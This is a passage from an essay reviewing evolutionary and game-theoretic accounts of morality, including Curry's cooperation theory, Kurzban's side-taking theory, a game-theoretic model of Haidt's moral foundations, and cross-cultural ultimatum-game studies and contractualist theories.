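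Several critics made this point in comments published with the study. The psychologist Paul Bloom doubted that any culture is indifferent to what people do with the corpse of someone they loved. He also thought it absurd to say that people outraged at a man for having sex with a pig are upset because he is a bad cooperator. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban pointed to bans on selling kidneys, which prevent exchanges that would benefit both sides. They argued that worries about coercion and about discouraging donors are exaggerated, and that the real reason for the opposition is a belief that the body is sacred. Their example is similar to the forum author's example of refusing to sell a grandparent's body.

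Curry replied that corpses can spread disease, so disposing of them properly protects other people. He suggested that sexual morality is largely cooperation applied to sex, since adultery breaks an agreement, seducing someone's partner resembles theft, and bestiality may be shameful because it suggests that a man can't attract a mate. He proposed that Hindus may ban killing cows because they regard the cow as a mother, a badge of their group, a benefactor they owe gratitude to, or a sign of wealth.

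Any of these might be true, but a theory that offers four explanations for one taboo hasn't predicted it. The theory is easier to test when it predicts what people will not moralize. Curry predicted that people would not regard purity as morally relevant in its own right, but his own survey contradicted this. On a scale from 1 to 6, British respondents rated purity's relevance at 3.80 on average, about the same as loyalty's at 3.77. He now suggests that disgust, like sympathy, may help to solve several different problems of cooperation. His lab lists sympathy, honesty, purity and liberty as values the theory has yet to explain, and leaves open whether there is more to morality than cooperation.

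A fairer test would take everything a society forbids and measure how much of it concerns cooperation. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* applies this approach to lists of acts that people in traditional societies expected the gods to punish. Doubt that current theories cover the full range of moral concerns outside the West motivated the study.

Curry claims that cooperation explains morality, not everything people value. When the philosopher David Wong objected that a worthwhile life also includes beauty and autonomy, Curry agreed that people have many aims that are not cooperative, but said these aims are not moral.

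### Why people condemn strangers

In *The evolved functions of morality*, Kurzban makes the more basic objection that Curry has explained why people cooperate and called the result morality, without explaining why people judge others. Inbreeding produces unhealthy children, which explains why most people don't want sex with a sibling but not why they mind what Julie and Mark do. In *Mysteries of morality*, DeScioli and Kurzban (2009) had already argued that conscience, which restrains a person's own conduct, and condemnation, which is aimed at other people's, probably depend on different mental mechanisms.

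Kurzban adds that moral judgements don't track the general good. Many people think it wrong to push one man off a bridge to save five others, but a mind designed to produce the best result for everyone would approve. He and Smith also cite a study in which people said they were more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, but judged both killings equally wrong. Concern for relatives seems to have affected what people were willing to do, but not what they judged wrong.

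In *A solution to the mysteries of morality*, DeScioli and Kurzban (2013) propose that condemnation helps bystanders choose the same side in a dispute. For example, when two villagers quarrel in front of ten neighbours, the neighbours may split five against five if they all support their own friends, and the fight will be long and damaging. If they always support the more powerful villager, they will agree, but that person can exploit everyone. If they instead oppose whoever broke a known rule, they will still agree, and no one person will win every time.

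For this purpose the rule doesn't have to be useful, as long as everyone knows it. The side-taking theory can therefore explain rules that help nobody. Kurzban's example is an Iranian woman who received 74 lashes in January 2024 for not covering her hair in public. The theory also explains why punishments can be far out of proportion to the offence, since on this view a demand for punishment mainly shows which side a person is on. And it explains why people claim to judge impartially even when they don't, because "he is my cousin" gives other bystanders no reason to take the same side.

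Curry has replied to both objections. He thinks people condemn others in order to decide whom to cooperate with, to warn friends and family, to improve their own reputations and to recruit allies against an offender. He also denies that a cooperative morality would always aim at the best total result. Evolution would have given people rules of thumb for cooperating, and these can misfire, especially in new situations such as organ transplants.

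His second reply is convincing. The strategy "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever" makes cooperation possible between Ann and Bob, but after one lapse it leaves them both with low payoffs. Rules can therefore support cooperation even when people follow them regardless of the consequences in particular cases. The first reply is less convincing, because neighbours can infer little from a woman's uncovered hair about whether she will repay a loan, unless they already treat covering it as a test of loyalty.

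The survey of 60 societies is in turn a problem for Kurzban's theory. If any rule would work for choosing sides, it is odd that no society in the sample had settled on a rule against helping relatives or returning favours. He can answer that societies tend to abandon rules that do too much damage, as many did with the ban on lending at interest. The two theories are also more similar than they look, because choosing the same side is a coordination game, like driving on the left. On Kurzban's account too, condemnation helps bystanders cooperate with one another, even when it does terrible harm to the person condemned.

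Comparing reactions to secret and widely known wrongs might help to separate the two theories. If people condemn to avoid bad partners, they should react just as strongly to a wrong that only they know about as to one that everyone has heard of, because a secret cheat is still dangerous to deal with. They should care much more about the widely known wrong if they condemn to join the majority.

### Seven values in conflict

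Even if Curry is right that morality has one function, the seven values he identifies can conflict. Apart from the Chuuk case, his survey found 18 passages in which two of the values clashed, and half of these set family against group. The data could not show how societies resolve such clashes, but Curry and his co-authors had the impression that some put family first and others the group. Wong gives an example from China. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

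The theory also complicates the claim that effective altruists have moved closer to what game theory recommends. Bloom asked what Curry would make of utilitarians who think relatives deserve no special concern. Curry called them outliers and suggested that they might have few family commitments, or might be trying to invent a new morality that will fail because it is not a stable way to cooperate. On his account, favouring one's family is one of the solutions to problems of cooperation, so people who give it up have simplified their values by discarding a form of cooperation.

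Curry would settle conflicts in favour of the greater opportunity for cooperation, but he offers no way to measure which is greater. The two herders' pasture could go to the stronger, go to the first to arrive, or be split equally. All three settlements avoid the fight and are worth 4 in total, so the total can't be used to choose between them. People tend to choose the one that suits them. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other for a shared reward. The player who did more thought it fairer to divide the money according to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer.

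## A game-theoretic model of the five foundations

Curry complained that Haidt's list of foundations does not come from any theory of cooperation. The economists Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025) have since tried to connect the two in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*. They translate care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity) into rules for playing simple games, and work out which rules natural selection would preserve. They accept Haidt's five foundations as an adequate description of how people make moral judgments, and ask whether evolution could have produced those five and left people with more than one.

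### Payoffs plus a moral bonus

In the model, members of a large population meet random partners and play a game in which each player has two options. The payoffs represent fitness, or reproductive success. In the single anonymous swap between Ann and Bob, for example, Ann gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only Bob defects.

Avataneo and colleagues call the table of a player's own payoffs Π. Players maximize P = Π + m(Π) rather than Π itself, where m is a moral principle, a rule that adds a bonus to some of the payoffs. The bonus is *x* when the partner cooperates and *y* when the partner defects, and the principle determines which of the player's own actions earns it. The bonus exists only in the player's mind. Feeling good about filling the bag doesn't lead someone to have more children, so selection acts on Π alone.

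In this model, a moral principle is the trait that must be evolutionarily stable, and the mutants are people with different preferences. Principles might spread through genes, learning which habits work, or imitation of successful people, and the mathematics is the same for all three.

Two of the five rules refer to the Kantian action, which is the action that gives the best result if both players take it. In the swap, the Kantian action is to cooperate. The name comes from Kant's demand that people act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

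| Foundation | Action that earns the bonus | If Bob cooperates | If Bob defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | The one that leaves the partner best off | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Fairness | The one that makes the two payoffs most equal | Cooperate | Defect |
| Loyalty | The one best for a partner who takes the Kantian action, and worst for a partner who does not | Cooperate | Defect |
| Authority | The one that puts the player furthest ahead of the partner | Defect | Defect |
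| Sanctity | The Kantian action, whatever the partner does | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The five rules give only three patterns here. Care and sanctity reward Ann for always cooperating, fairness and loyalty reward her for doing the same as Bob, and authority rewards her for always defecting.

A small bonus doesn't change Ann's choice. When Bob cooperates, she gives up 2 by cooperating too, so she does it only if *x* is at least 2. When Bob defects, she loses 1 by cooperating, so care or sanctity makes her cooperate only if *y* is at least 1. Fairness and loyalty never make her cooperate with a defector, and authority adds to her existing temptation to defect.

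### Why the bonus must be exactly 2

The model assumes that partners can see each other's preferences. Suppose everyone has a bonus of *x* = 1. Nobody cooperates, and everyone gets 1. A few mutants with *x* = 2 could defect against the majority and cooperate among themselves. They would get 1 from most swaps and 3 from the occasional swap with one another, so they would spread.

Suppose that everyone is fair-minded, with *x* = 4 and *y* = 0. They all cooperate and each get 3. A mutant then arrives who tosses a coin before every swap and cooperates only on heads. Ann knows this but still cooperates. She values mutual cooperation at 3 + 4 = 7, so cooperating is worth 3.5 to her on average, while defecting is worth only 3. The mutant therefore averages 4, more than the fair-minded majority gets. With *x* = 2, cooperating would be worth only 2.5 to Ann, so she would defect and the mutant would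 average 0.5.

A stable bonus is therefore only just large enough for people to cooperate with each other, so the slightest doubt about a partner makes them defect. In their *Online Appendix*, Avataneo and colleagues also give the limits on *y*. Care and sanctity are stable in this game only if *y* is below 1, so they never lead anyone to cooperate with a cheat. Fairness and loyalty are stable with any *y*, and authority is never stable. Four foundations can survive in the swap, but all four then produce the same behaviour. Ann may cooperate because she cares about Bob, and Bob because he likes equal shares, but selection cannot favour either motive over the other.

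### Telling the five apart

Other games separate the foundations. Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet at one of two cafés, a good one or a poor one nearer home. Each gets 4 if they meet at the good café and 3 if they meet at the poor one. If they miss each other, whoever went to the good café gets 1 and whoever went to the poor one gets 2, because the walk is shorter.

The Kantian action is to go to the good café. If Bob goes to the poor one, care and fairness reward Ann for joining him, because that raises his payoff from 2 to 3 and makes their payoffs equal. Sanctity still rewards her for going to the good café. Counterintuitively, loyalty does too, because its rule rewards leaving Bob on his own when he has not taken the Kantian action. Authority rewards her for choosing the poor café wherever Bob goes, because her payoff there is never lower than his.

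Care and sanctity therefore give the same result in the swap but different results in the café game, while care and fairness differ only in the swap. These two games are enough to distinguish all five rules. Avataneo and colleagues prove that any two foundations can produce different stable behaviour in at least one game.

They also prove that the five together can produce every evolutionarily stable pattern of preferences, apart from special cases such as exact ties between payoffs. Some unstable patterns remain out of reach. For example, no foundation could make Ann always prefer whichever café Bob is not in. Avataneo and colleagues consider it an advantage that so few patterns are stable, since punishment in repeated games can sustain almost any norm.

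The proof rests on the fact that stable preferences must nearly always make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, because otherwise mutants who cooperated with each other would do better. Such preferences favour either cooperating whatever the partner does, or cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors. Any set of principles that can produce both patterns in every game therefore covers all stable preferences.

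Two foundations are enough for this. Sanctity always rewards cooperating, and fairness rewards matching the partner in nearly every game, so together they are sufficient. Care and loyalty are also sufficient together, because in both the swap and the cafés, one produces the first of these patterns and the other produces the second. Every sufficient set includes at least one of these pairs, neither of which contains authority.

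Each pair has one individualizing and one binding foundation. Avataneo and colleagues suggest that this fits the view that answers to Haidt's questionnaire have only two dimensions. The support is weak, because two non-overlapping pairs picked at random from the five foundations would each have one foundation of each kind in 6 cases out of 15. And if the individualizing foundations were interchangeable, and the binding ones were too, care and sanctity should also be a sufficient pair, but they are not.

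Either pair is enough on its own, so an ordinary game with any stable principle has at least two. Some games have none. If the payoff for cheating a cooperator were 7 instead of 5, no principle would be stable, because a cheat and a victim would get 7 between them, more than the 6 from mutual cooperation.

This is a mathematical argument that evolution can leave people with a mixture of values, but the mixture may be invisible for long periods. People with different principles can behave identically in every swap for generations, then discover that they disagree when they start going to cafés.

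### One principle for a planner

Avataneo and colleagues next imagine a planner who can teach moral principles to children but cannot protect those principles from selection afterwards. The planner wants to secure every available gain in fitness with as few principles as possible. Either fairness or loyalty alone is enough.

Curry's example of two herders shows why the other principles fail. The herders get 2 each by sharing the pasture, 4 and 0 if one bullies the other into giving way, and −3 each if they fight. Care and sanctity reward sharing, but they also reward giving way to a bully, so bullies prosper. Fairness and loyalty reward fighting back, and they are stable here if that reward is more than 3, the amount a herder loses by fighting a bully instead of giving way. These two principles are stable in every game that has a stable principle.

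Liberals tend to emphasize fairness and conservatives loyalty, so Avataneo and colleagues interpret the result to mean that a purely liberal or purely conservative code would be enough. In their view, a society needs only one moral principle to get the benefits of cooperation, even though evolution on its own allows several.

### Moral overdrive

Some principles stay stable however strong they become. Avataneo and colleagues call this moral overdrive, and define it as a case in which *x* and *y* can be multiplied by any number above 1 without making the principle unstable. Someone for whom sanctity outweighs everything will always go to the good café. Nobody can exploit this, because meeting there is the best outcome for everyone. But two selfish people could have met there too, so the fanaticism has no added benefit.

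In the swap, a principle with *x* = 2 raises everyone's payoff from 1 to 3, but doubling the bonus lets the coin-tosser in. Avataneo and colleagues prove that no principle, in any game, can both improve on the best that selfish players could achieve and survive being multiplied without limit. Among games with two options, only prisoner's dilemmas and contests like the herders' leave room for improvement.

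The theorem applies to the two bonuses together, but their limits differ. In the swap, fairness is stable for any value of *y*, the bonus for defecting against a defector, but the bonus for cooperating has a limit. A population's hatred of being cheated could therefore be unlimited.

The exact value of *x* is less plausible. If the payoff for cheating a cooperator rose from 5 to 6, the stable bonus would rise from 2 to 3, so a conscience of fixed strength could not be stable in both games. The model avoids this problem by letting the bonuses differ from game to game, but real people would need a moral sense that adjusted precisely to the payoff for cheating in each one.

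### What the definitions leave out

In Haidt's questionnaire, authority means obeying an officer or teaching children respect, but in the model it means wanting to have more than the other player. Avataneo and colleagues argue that high rank in early societies brought food and mates, so wanting deference amounted to wanting favourable inequality. That may describe the officer but not the soldier who obeys. The researchers acknowledge that the model leaves out deference, and explain that a game between two players with identical options has no hierarchy to defer to.

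The model has no in-groups either, so loyalty becomes kindness to people who behave well and spite towards people who do not. Avataneo and colleagues defend this definition by saying that good loyalty has limits, and that an employee who reports a law-breaking employer is not disloyal. But the definition excludes the loyalty many people feel to relatives, comrades or countries that have behaved badly. It also weakens the comparison with conservative morality, since conservatives who score high on loyalty are expressing attachment to a particular group.

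Of the five foundations, sanctity changes most in the model. Avataneo and colleagues argue that hygiene rules protected the whole community from disease at some cost to each person, that people later extended their disgust to other conduct, and that a saint is now someone entirely selfless. They concede that some ethnographers think sacred rules arose by cultural accident and benefit nobody. Their definition can't be used to judge the family that ate its dog, because the meal didn't affect anyone else's payoff. Nor can it be used to judge the sale of a grandparent's body to a willing buyer. The model shows how a taste for doing one's part could evolve, but it doesn't resolve the hardest cases for a cooperative theory.

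These definitions also affect the one empirical test. Avataneo and colleagues compare the prisoner's dilemma with a large market, where no single trader can affect another's payoff. Care therefore has no role in such a market, while sanctity can grow without limit. From this they predict more sanctity and less care in countries that rely more on markets.

They tested this with the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. It has no questions about the five foundations, so they used substitutes. For sanctity, they used an index of "postmaterialism", which is high for people who rank democracy and free speech above low prices and law and order. For care, they used answers about how important it is to help people living nearby. They measured market orientation by averaging the World Economic Forum's scores for goods market efficiency, labour market efficiency, financial development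 and market size. The results matched both predictions.

The finding about sanctity has little to do with Haidt's foundation, though. Purity scores on his revised questionnaire were lowest in Ireland and highest in Egypt, which doesn't suggest that purity rises with market efficiency. Both results also have a simpler explanation. Countries with efficient markets tend to be rich, and people in rich countries can worry less about prices and depend less on their neighbours.

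### Seeing a partner's motives

Avataneo and colleagues cite some evidence that people can read each other's moral character. In one experiment, strangers who talked for 10 or 30 minutes before playing a prisoner's dilemma predicted each other's choices better than strangers who had not talked. In another, viewers could pick out altruists from videos of people telling the story of Little Red Riding Hood. These abilities are real, but the model works only if people can read character with near-certainty.

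The *Online Appendix* considers the case where each player independently has a small chance of failing to recognize the other's preferences. With *x* at exactly 2, a player who can't tell whether the partner is a cheat will defect. A player who recognizes a trustworthy partner will also defect, because the partner may not have recognized them. Cooperation breaks down, and no stable principle remains in the prisoner's dilemma or the herders' contest, the only games in which morality brought a gain.

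If recognition always succeeds or fails for both players at once, stable principles still exist in dilemmas like the swap but not in the herders' contest. The results about distinguishing the foundations and about the two sufficient pairs hold in both versions of the model.

Avataneo and colleagues have partly extended the model to games with more than two options. They cover only care and loyalty in games where the players' interests conflict in an orderly way, and find that moral overdrive still never brings a gain. They have not managed to prove that one principle would still be enough for the planner.

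### Models with a single moral dimension

Earlier evolutionary models that relied on individual selection produced only one moral dimension, and everyone in them was moral to the same degree. The difference comes largely from what the models assume about information. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) showed that a stable outcome must be efficient if players can see each other's preferences, but must be an equilibrium of the fitness payoffs if they cannot. In the swap, that equilibrium is mutual defection. Avataneo and colleagues took their definition of stability from this paper.

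In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) found another way for morality to survive. They kept preferences private but dropped the assumption that people meet at random. Relatives, neighbours and members of the same religion often deal with each other and often share values. They measure this tendency for similar people to meet with an index of assortativity, which for a rare type is the chance that its partner is of the same type.

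They then show that selection favours people who maximize

(1 − κ) × (their own payoff) + κ × (the payoff they would get if their partner acted as they do).

The degree of morality is a number, κ. A person with κ = 0 is selfish, and one with κ = 1 always does what would be best if everybody did it. The stable value of κ equals the index of assortativity, which is the proportion of cases in which a rare mutant meets its own kind, who act as it does. In the rest, it meets the majority. People with the stable κ give these two possibilities the same weights, so they already behave in the way that would be best for a mutant, and no mutant can beat them.

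With the payoffs in the swap, a population with κ of one quarter or less always defects, and one with κ of two thirds or more always cooperates. Between those values, people cooperate with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ). If half of a rare type's partners are of the same type, κ is one half and people cooperate two thirds of the time.

In the later model's terms, this world has sanctity as its only principle. Alger and Weibull (2016) describe such environments as "starkly simplified", and the theory doesn't explain why people answer moral questionnaires so differently. But it conflicts with the five-foundation model less than it seems to, because Alger and Weibull's theorem rules out only rare types that behave differently from the majority. A type that behaves the same way from a different motive earns the same payoff and can remain. Part of the disagreement about how many values evolution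 allows is therefore about whether to count motives or behaviour.

Evolution doesn't always favour kindness when people can see each other's motives, either. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023), a review of the field, describes two people fishing in the same lake, where each one's effort leaves fewer fish for the other. If both maximize their own fitness, each makes an effort of 4 and gets a payoff of 16. If one of them is spiteful and counts half of whatever the other gains as a loss, that person fishes harder, at 4.52, and the other anticipates this and cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful one then gets about 16.02, so spite spreads. If each person's effort instead makes the other's more productive, as in teamwork, moderate altruism is stable.

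Dekel and colleagues found that visible preferences lead to efficient outcomes. That result does not carry over to the lake, where people can choose any level of effort and the analysis allows only preferences that put a fixed weight on the other person's payoff. Among those preferences, the stable one treats each unit the other person gains as a loss of one fifth of a unit. When everyone has this preference, each person gets about 15.6, less than when nobody is spiteful.

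## Rules for sharing in different cultures

In evolutionary models, spite can be stable in one setting and altruism in another, so researchers have to observe how people divide things. They often use the ultimatum game, in which one player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their share. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expects this should offer the smallest amount possible.

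When university students play the ultimatum game, their most common offer in many countries is half and their average is 40 to 45 per cent. Responders turn down offers of 20 per cent about half the time. This looked like a universal sense of fairness until 1996, when the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26 per cent on average, and responders refused only one of 21 offers.

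### Fifteen small societies

In *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) tested whether the Machiguenga were unusual by running the game with 564 pairs of people in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. Players divided at least a day's wages, and they played only once, without knowing who their partners were. The table shows some of the results.

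| Group | Average offer (%) | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57 | not comparable |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48 | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | 44 | 2 of 56 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43 | 8 of 30 |
| Achuar, Ecuador | 43 | 2 of 15 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38 | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37 | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33 | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26 | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25 | 0 of 14 |

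(In Lamalera, responders saw offers that the researcher had invented.)

Proposers did not commonly offer the minimum in any society. Responders were closer to the selfish model, and in about half of the societies they accepted nearly every offer. The Au and Gnau refused offers of more than half about as often as low ones, which neither selfishness nor a preference for equal shares explains.

The reason may be that people in Au and Gnau villages gain status by giving, and anyone who accepts a large gift owes the giver a debt, which the giver may call in at an awkward time, perhaps by demanding political support. Other groups also played in ways that resembled their customs. The whale hunters of Lamalera divide each catch into fixed shares for the crew, the sailmaker and others. Aché hunters leave their kill outside the camp for others to find, and take no share of it themselves. The Hadza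 also share meat widely, but they complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat home.

Most of these explanations came after the results, and someone who knows a community well can usually find a custom that fits. If the Aché had made low offers and the Hadza high ones, their meat-sharing could have explained that too. The Orma case is stronger because the players themselves noticed that one of the games they played resembled a local custom. In this game, people put money into a pot, and the experimenter increased the total and divided it equally among them. The Orma called it "the harambee game", after their village collections for roads and schools, and put in 58 per cent of their money on average.

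### Fear, generosity and markets

A proposer may offer 40 per cent because she likes fair shares or because she fears a refusal. Henrich and colleagues used the refusals in each society to estimate which offer would have earned proposers the most. The average offer was higher than that wherever they could make the estimate, but in six societies it was only a little above what a very pessimistic proposer would have offered to be safe.

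The dictator game removes this fear, because the second player has to accept whatever the first one gives. Orma, Hadza and Tsimane players still gave 31, 20 and 32 per cent. Hardly anyone gave nothing, although that is the most common choice among students. These gifts were 14 to 40 per cent smaller than the same groups' ultimatum offers, which roughly indicates how much of those offers came from fear.

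The researchers also ranked the societies in two ways. One ranking measured how far people's livelihoods depended on cooperation outside the immediate family. The other combined market trade, settlement size and political complexity into an index of market integration. The best fit to the average offers was

offer = 26.1% + 2.1 × (cooperation rank) + 1.2 × (market index).

Lamalera, with a cooperation rank of 7 and a market index of 9, has a predicted offer of 52 per cent, close to the actual 57. Together the two rankings account for 47 per cent of the variation in offers between societies.

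The Achuar and the Quichua illustrate the 53 per cent of variation that the formula does not explain. It predicts an offer of 31 per cent for both groups, but the Achuar offered 43 per cent and the Quichua 25. The two groups live in the same place, often intermarry, and played against randomly chosen members of both groups, so their proposers faced the same risk of refusal. The difference must come from something the groups have learned or expect, not from their surroundings.

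Trade with strangers might teach people to deal fairly, or fair-minded people might find it easier to trade. Henrich and colleagues say they can't tell which. If trade changed people individually, those who traded most should have made the highest offers. But in most of the societies, wage work and other contact with markets made no clear difference to offers. Sex, age, wealth and schooling didn't reliably predict them either. Markets may instead change the customs of a whole group, including members who seldom trade.

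The study has several weaknesses. Some groups had only ten pairs. The fieldworkers who ran the games also made the rankings, by standing in line and swapping places until nobody wanted to move. Procedures also varied. The researcher who worked with the Aché compared the game to sharing the fat of a hunted animal, which may have prompted them to share. Still, differences in procedure can't explain all the results, since Henrich used the same procedure with the Machiguenga and with students in Los Angeles, who offered 48 per cent.

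In 2010, Henrich and others published a later round of experiments in fifteen populations. They measured market integration by the share of their calories that people bought, which avoided the subjectivity of the earlier rankings. Offers again rose with market integration. On some measures, offers were also higher among followers of a world religion, and people in larger communities were more willing to punish unfairness. These results are still correlations, so they don't show whether markets make people fairer.

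### Punishment can preserve any norm

Neighbours keep such different customs for generations partly because cooperation in groups needs enforcement. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that in evolutionary models, returning favours is unlikely to sustain cooperation in groups of more than about ten people unless they are close relatives. Punishment can do so in much larger groups, but it can sustain other behaviour equally well, a point Boyd and Richerson make in the title of their 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

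Suppose a village has 20 people. Digging an irrigation ditch takes 2 points from each digger and gives everyone in the village, including the digger, 0.5 points. Climbing a hill barefoot also takes 2 points from the climber but benefits nobody. Whenever someone breaks the village's norm, each of the other 19 villagers punishes them, which takes 1 point from the offender and 0.1 points from the punisher.

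| Norm | Each person's payoff if all obey | Payoff to a lone offender |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must dig | 8 | −9.5 |
| Nobody may dig | 0 | −20.5 |
| Everyone must climb the hill | −2 | −19 |

Without punishment, a villager who stayed at home while the others dug would get 9.5 instead of 8, so the villagers would stop digging. With punishment, all three norms are equilibria, including the one that leaves everybody worse off than with no norm. A villager might obey the norm but save 0.1 by not punishing offenders. The village can prevent this by also punishing anyone who fails to punish them.

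The example assumes that everyone already punishes. In a village with no norm, if only one person punished neighbours for not climbing the hill, each would lose 1, which is less than the 2 they would lose by climbing. It would take three punishers to make climbing worthwhile, but only two to make digging worthwhile, because each digger gets 0.5 back. Useful norms are therefore slightly easier to start, and villages may copy the neighbour with the best harvests. But a pointless norm can last a long time once it is in place.

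If everyone knows that people in a group refuse offers below 40 per cent, a proposer does best by offering 40 per cent, and if they refuse only offers below 15 per cent, by offering 15. Game theory can explain why a group has a norm about shares and why its members follow it, but it doesn't determine which norm they have. Curry's seven types of cooperation help to predict which norms will be useful, but a group may still have a less useful one.

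### Luck and effort

A visitor provides the money in these games, and nobody has worked for it. This matters if people have different rules for sharing what they get by luck and what they get by effort, as the evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (2006) argue in *Evolutionary Psychology, Moral Heuristics, and the Law*. Foragers often share meat with the whole camp but keep most gathered plants within the family. Cosmides and Tooby think the important difference is how much luck is involved in getting each food.

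An Aché hunter who makes a proper effort comes home with nothing four times out of ten, and one hunter's bad days are largely unrelated to another's. If their luck is independent, two hunters who share will both fail on 16 days in 100, and five will all fail on only one. Success in gathering depends more on effort, so sharing plants widely would mostly transfer food from people who had worked to people who hadn't. The recipients would be no more likely to have food to give the next week.

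Cosmides and Tooby infer that natural selection gave people separate sharing rules, or heuristics, one for helping people who have had bad luck and another for refusing those who could have worked but didn't. In experiments in Japan and the United States, students were more willing to share money, and more likely to demand a share, when getting it depended on luck, even if the effort was the same. This was true whatever their general views about how resources should be distributed.

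People rarely notice these rules until someone breaks them. In George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion*, Alfred Doolittle argues that he should get more charity than the deserving poor because he needs as much food as they do and much more drink. Audiences find this funny because they already know that idleness is supposed to count against him.

People who follow the same rules for sharing can support opposite policies. In American debates about homelessness, people who want more public help talk about unemployment, discrimination and mental illness, while their opponents talk about laziness and drugs. The first side replies that addiction is an illness. Both sides accept that people deserve help if they are unlucky but not if they are idle, and they disagree about which of these explains homelessness. A voter who learned that a man had lost his job because a factory closed, not because he stopped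 turning up, might change sides without changing her values.

This can't fully explain the disagreement. Some people would feed the idle because hunger is bad whatever caused it, and some object to taxes even when they help the unlucky. The heuristics also don't explain the ultimatum results on their own. People everywhere should share a windfall generously, yet the Machiguenga offered about a quarter of theirs. Perhaps the luck rule encourages people to share, and local custom determines how much.

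Rules that worked in a camp of 50 people may also do harm in a country of millions. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of rent control, which appeals to the impulse to help the unlucky but, they argue, discourages landlords from building and letting homes. They cite a study in which American cities with rent control had more homelessness. This is weak evidence, because cities where housing is already scarce are more likely to control rents. But their general point doesn't depend on the study, because natural selection favoured these heuristics for helping the people who had them, not for making everyone better off.

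In *The Evolution of Moral Cognition* (2019), Cosmides, Guzmán and Tooby extend the argument to the rest of social life. A friend who never returns a favour will eventually lose the friendship, but a close relative can keep receiving help without helping in return. Killing a member of one's own group commonly brings shame, while killing an enemy may bring praise. They conclude that no single principle is likely to fit all moral intuitions. They also think the variety may be orderly, just as a whale's fin and a chimpanzee's arm look different but have matching bones.

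### Cheap substitutes for agreement

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues think that a single principle can unify much of this variety. Contractualism is the view that the right arrangements are those that everyone affected would agree to. Ideally, people would negotiate every case until they found a solution that made everyone better off than having no agreement. Negotiating every case would take too long, so people use shortcuts that give roughly the same answer with less effort, which is what "resource-rational" means.

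On this account, following rules and weighing consequences are both substitutes for negotiation. Suppose an office worker is hungry and knows that an absent colleague keeps granola bars in her desk. He could phone and ask her, imagine what she would say, or follow the office rule against taking things from other people's desks. The rule takes the least thought, but it is wrong when she would gladly have let him have one. People can also agree in advance on how much each person's interests should count, as parents do when they decide to treat their children equally, and then work out what is best in each case.

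In the most useful experiment, participants judged whether a person could paint a neighbour's house blue in return for a large sum while the neighbour was out of reach. Suppose the sum is £10,000 and the neighbour would put up with a blue house for £3,000. A strict rule about other people's property forbids the painting at any price. Someone who cares only about the total gain should approve even if the neighbour gets nothing, because £10,000 outweighs the loss. Someone who imagines a negotiation should approve only if the neighbour gets at least £3,000. Participants accepted the painting when the neighbour received a large enough share, which fits the imagined negotiation best.

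People can also imagine an agreement about a rule by asking what would happen if everybody did the same. An angler may decide not to use a new kind of hook that would empty the lake if every angler used it, even though one hook does no harm. Levine and colleagues cite studies in which many people judged acts this way without prompting. Their evidence from children is less decisive. Young children think it acceptable to hurt someone slightly to protect that person from greater harm. The victim would probably agree to this, but comparing the two harms gives the same answer.

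The theory also suggests that an unfamiliar custom that looks arbitrary may be a sensible agreement about conditions a stranger can't see. Levine and colleagues imagine a traveller in a village where anyone may take unlimited water from a nearby well, but only one bucket a week from a distant well, or one a day if they are pregnant or ill. The traveller can guess from these rules that the distant well holds less water and that its water is cleaner.

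The theory implies that people should rely on rules in routine matters and think about what others would agree to when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. It would count against the theory if people kept to a rule in a rare emergency, knowing that everyone affected would waive it, or if children made these judgements before they could reason about what others would accept. Researchers haven't yet established whether the judgements or the reasoning develops first. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that people's persistent use of stored rules already shows that limits on computation alone don't determine how people make moral decisions.

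Other cases fall outside the theory. Julie and Mark, the siblings in Haidt's story, both agreed to have sex, yet most people who hear the story still condemn it. Levine and colleagues accept that they can't explain this. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd adds judgements about animals and people not yet born, who can't bargain with anyone.

Another case is the desperate worker who accepts terrible pay because the alternative is worse. Both sides gain from the deal, but many people think it wrong. Levine and colleagues suggest that people might have agreed on a more equal rule if they were settling all such cases at once, without knowing which side they would be on. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a theorist can say that people who approve of an unequal split imagined a bargain over the single case, while people who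 disapprove imagined one over a general rule. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue instead that people bring standards of fairness to the bargaining. If so, those standards can't all come from agreement.

Even if moral rules are approximations that save effort, they might approximate something other than what people would agree to. Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue in *What is Morality for?* that a theorist could equally explain the rules as shortcuts to the best overall consequences. Experiments like the one with the blue house are therefore more informative than examples of people saving effort, because they separate what everyone would accept from what produces the largest total benefit.

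### One problem or many values

An essay from ProSocial World compares universal moral intuitions to anchors and local norms to buoys, which can drift only a short way from them. Much of the evidence about sharing fits this comparison. Foragers pool meat but not plants because hunting is riskier, and average offers rise where people depend more on others outside the family. In these cases, people in different places are solving similar problems under different conditions.

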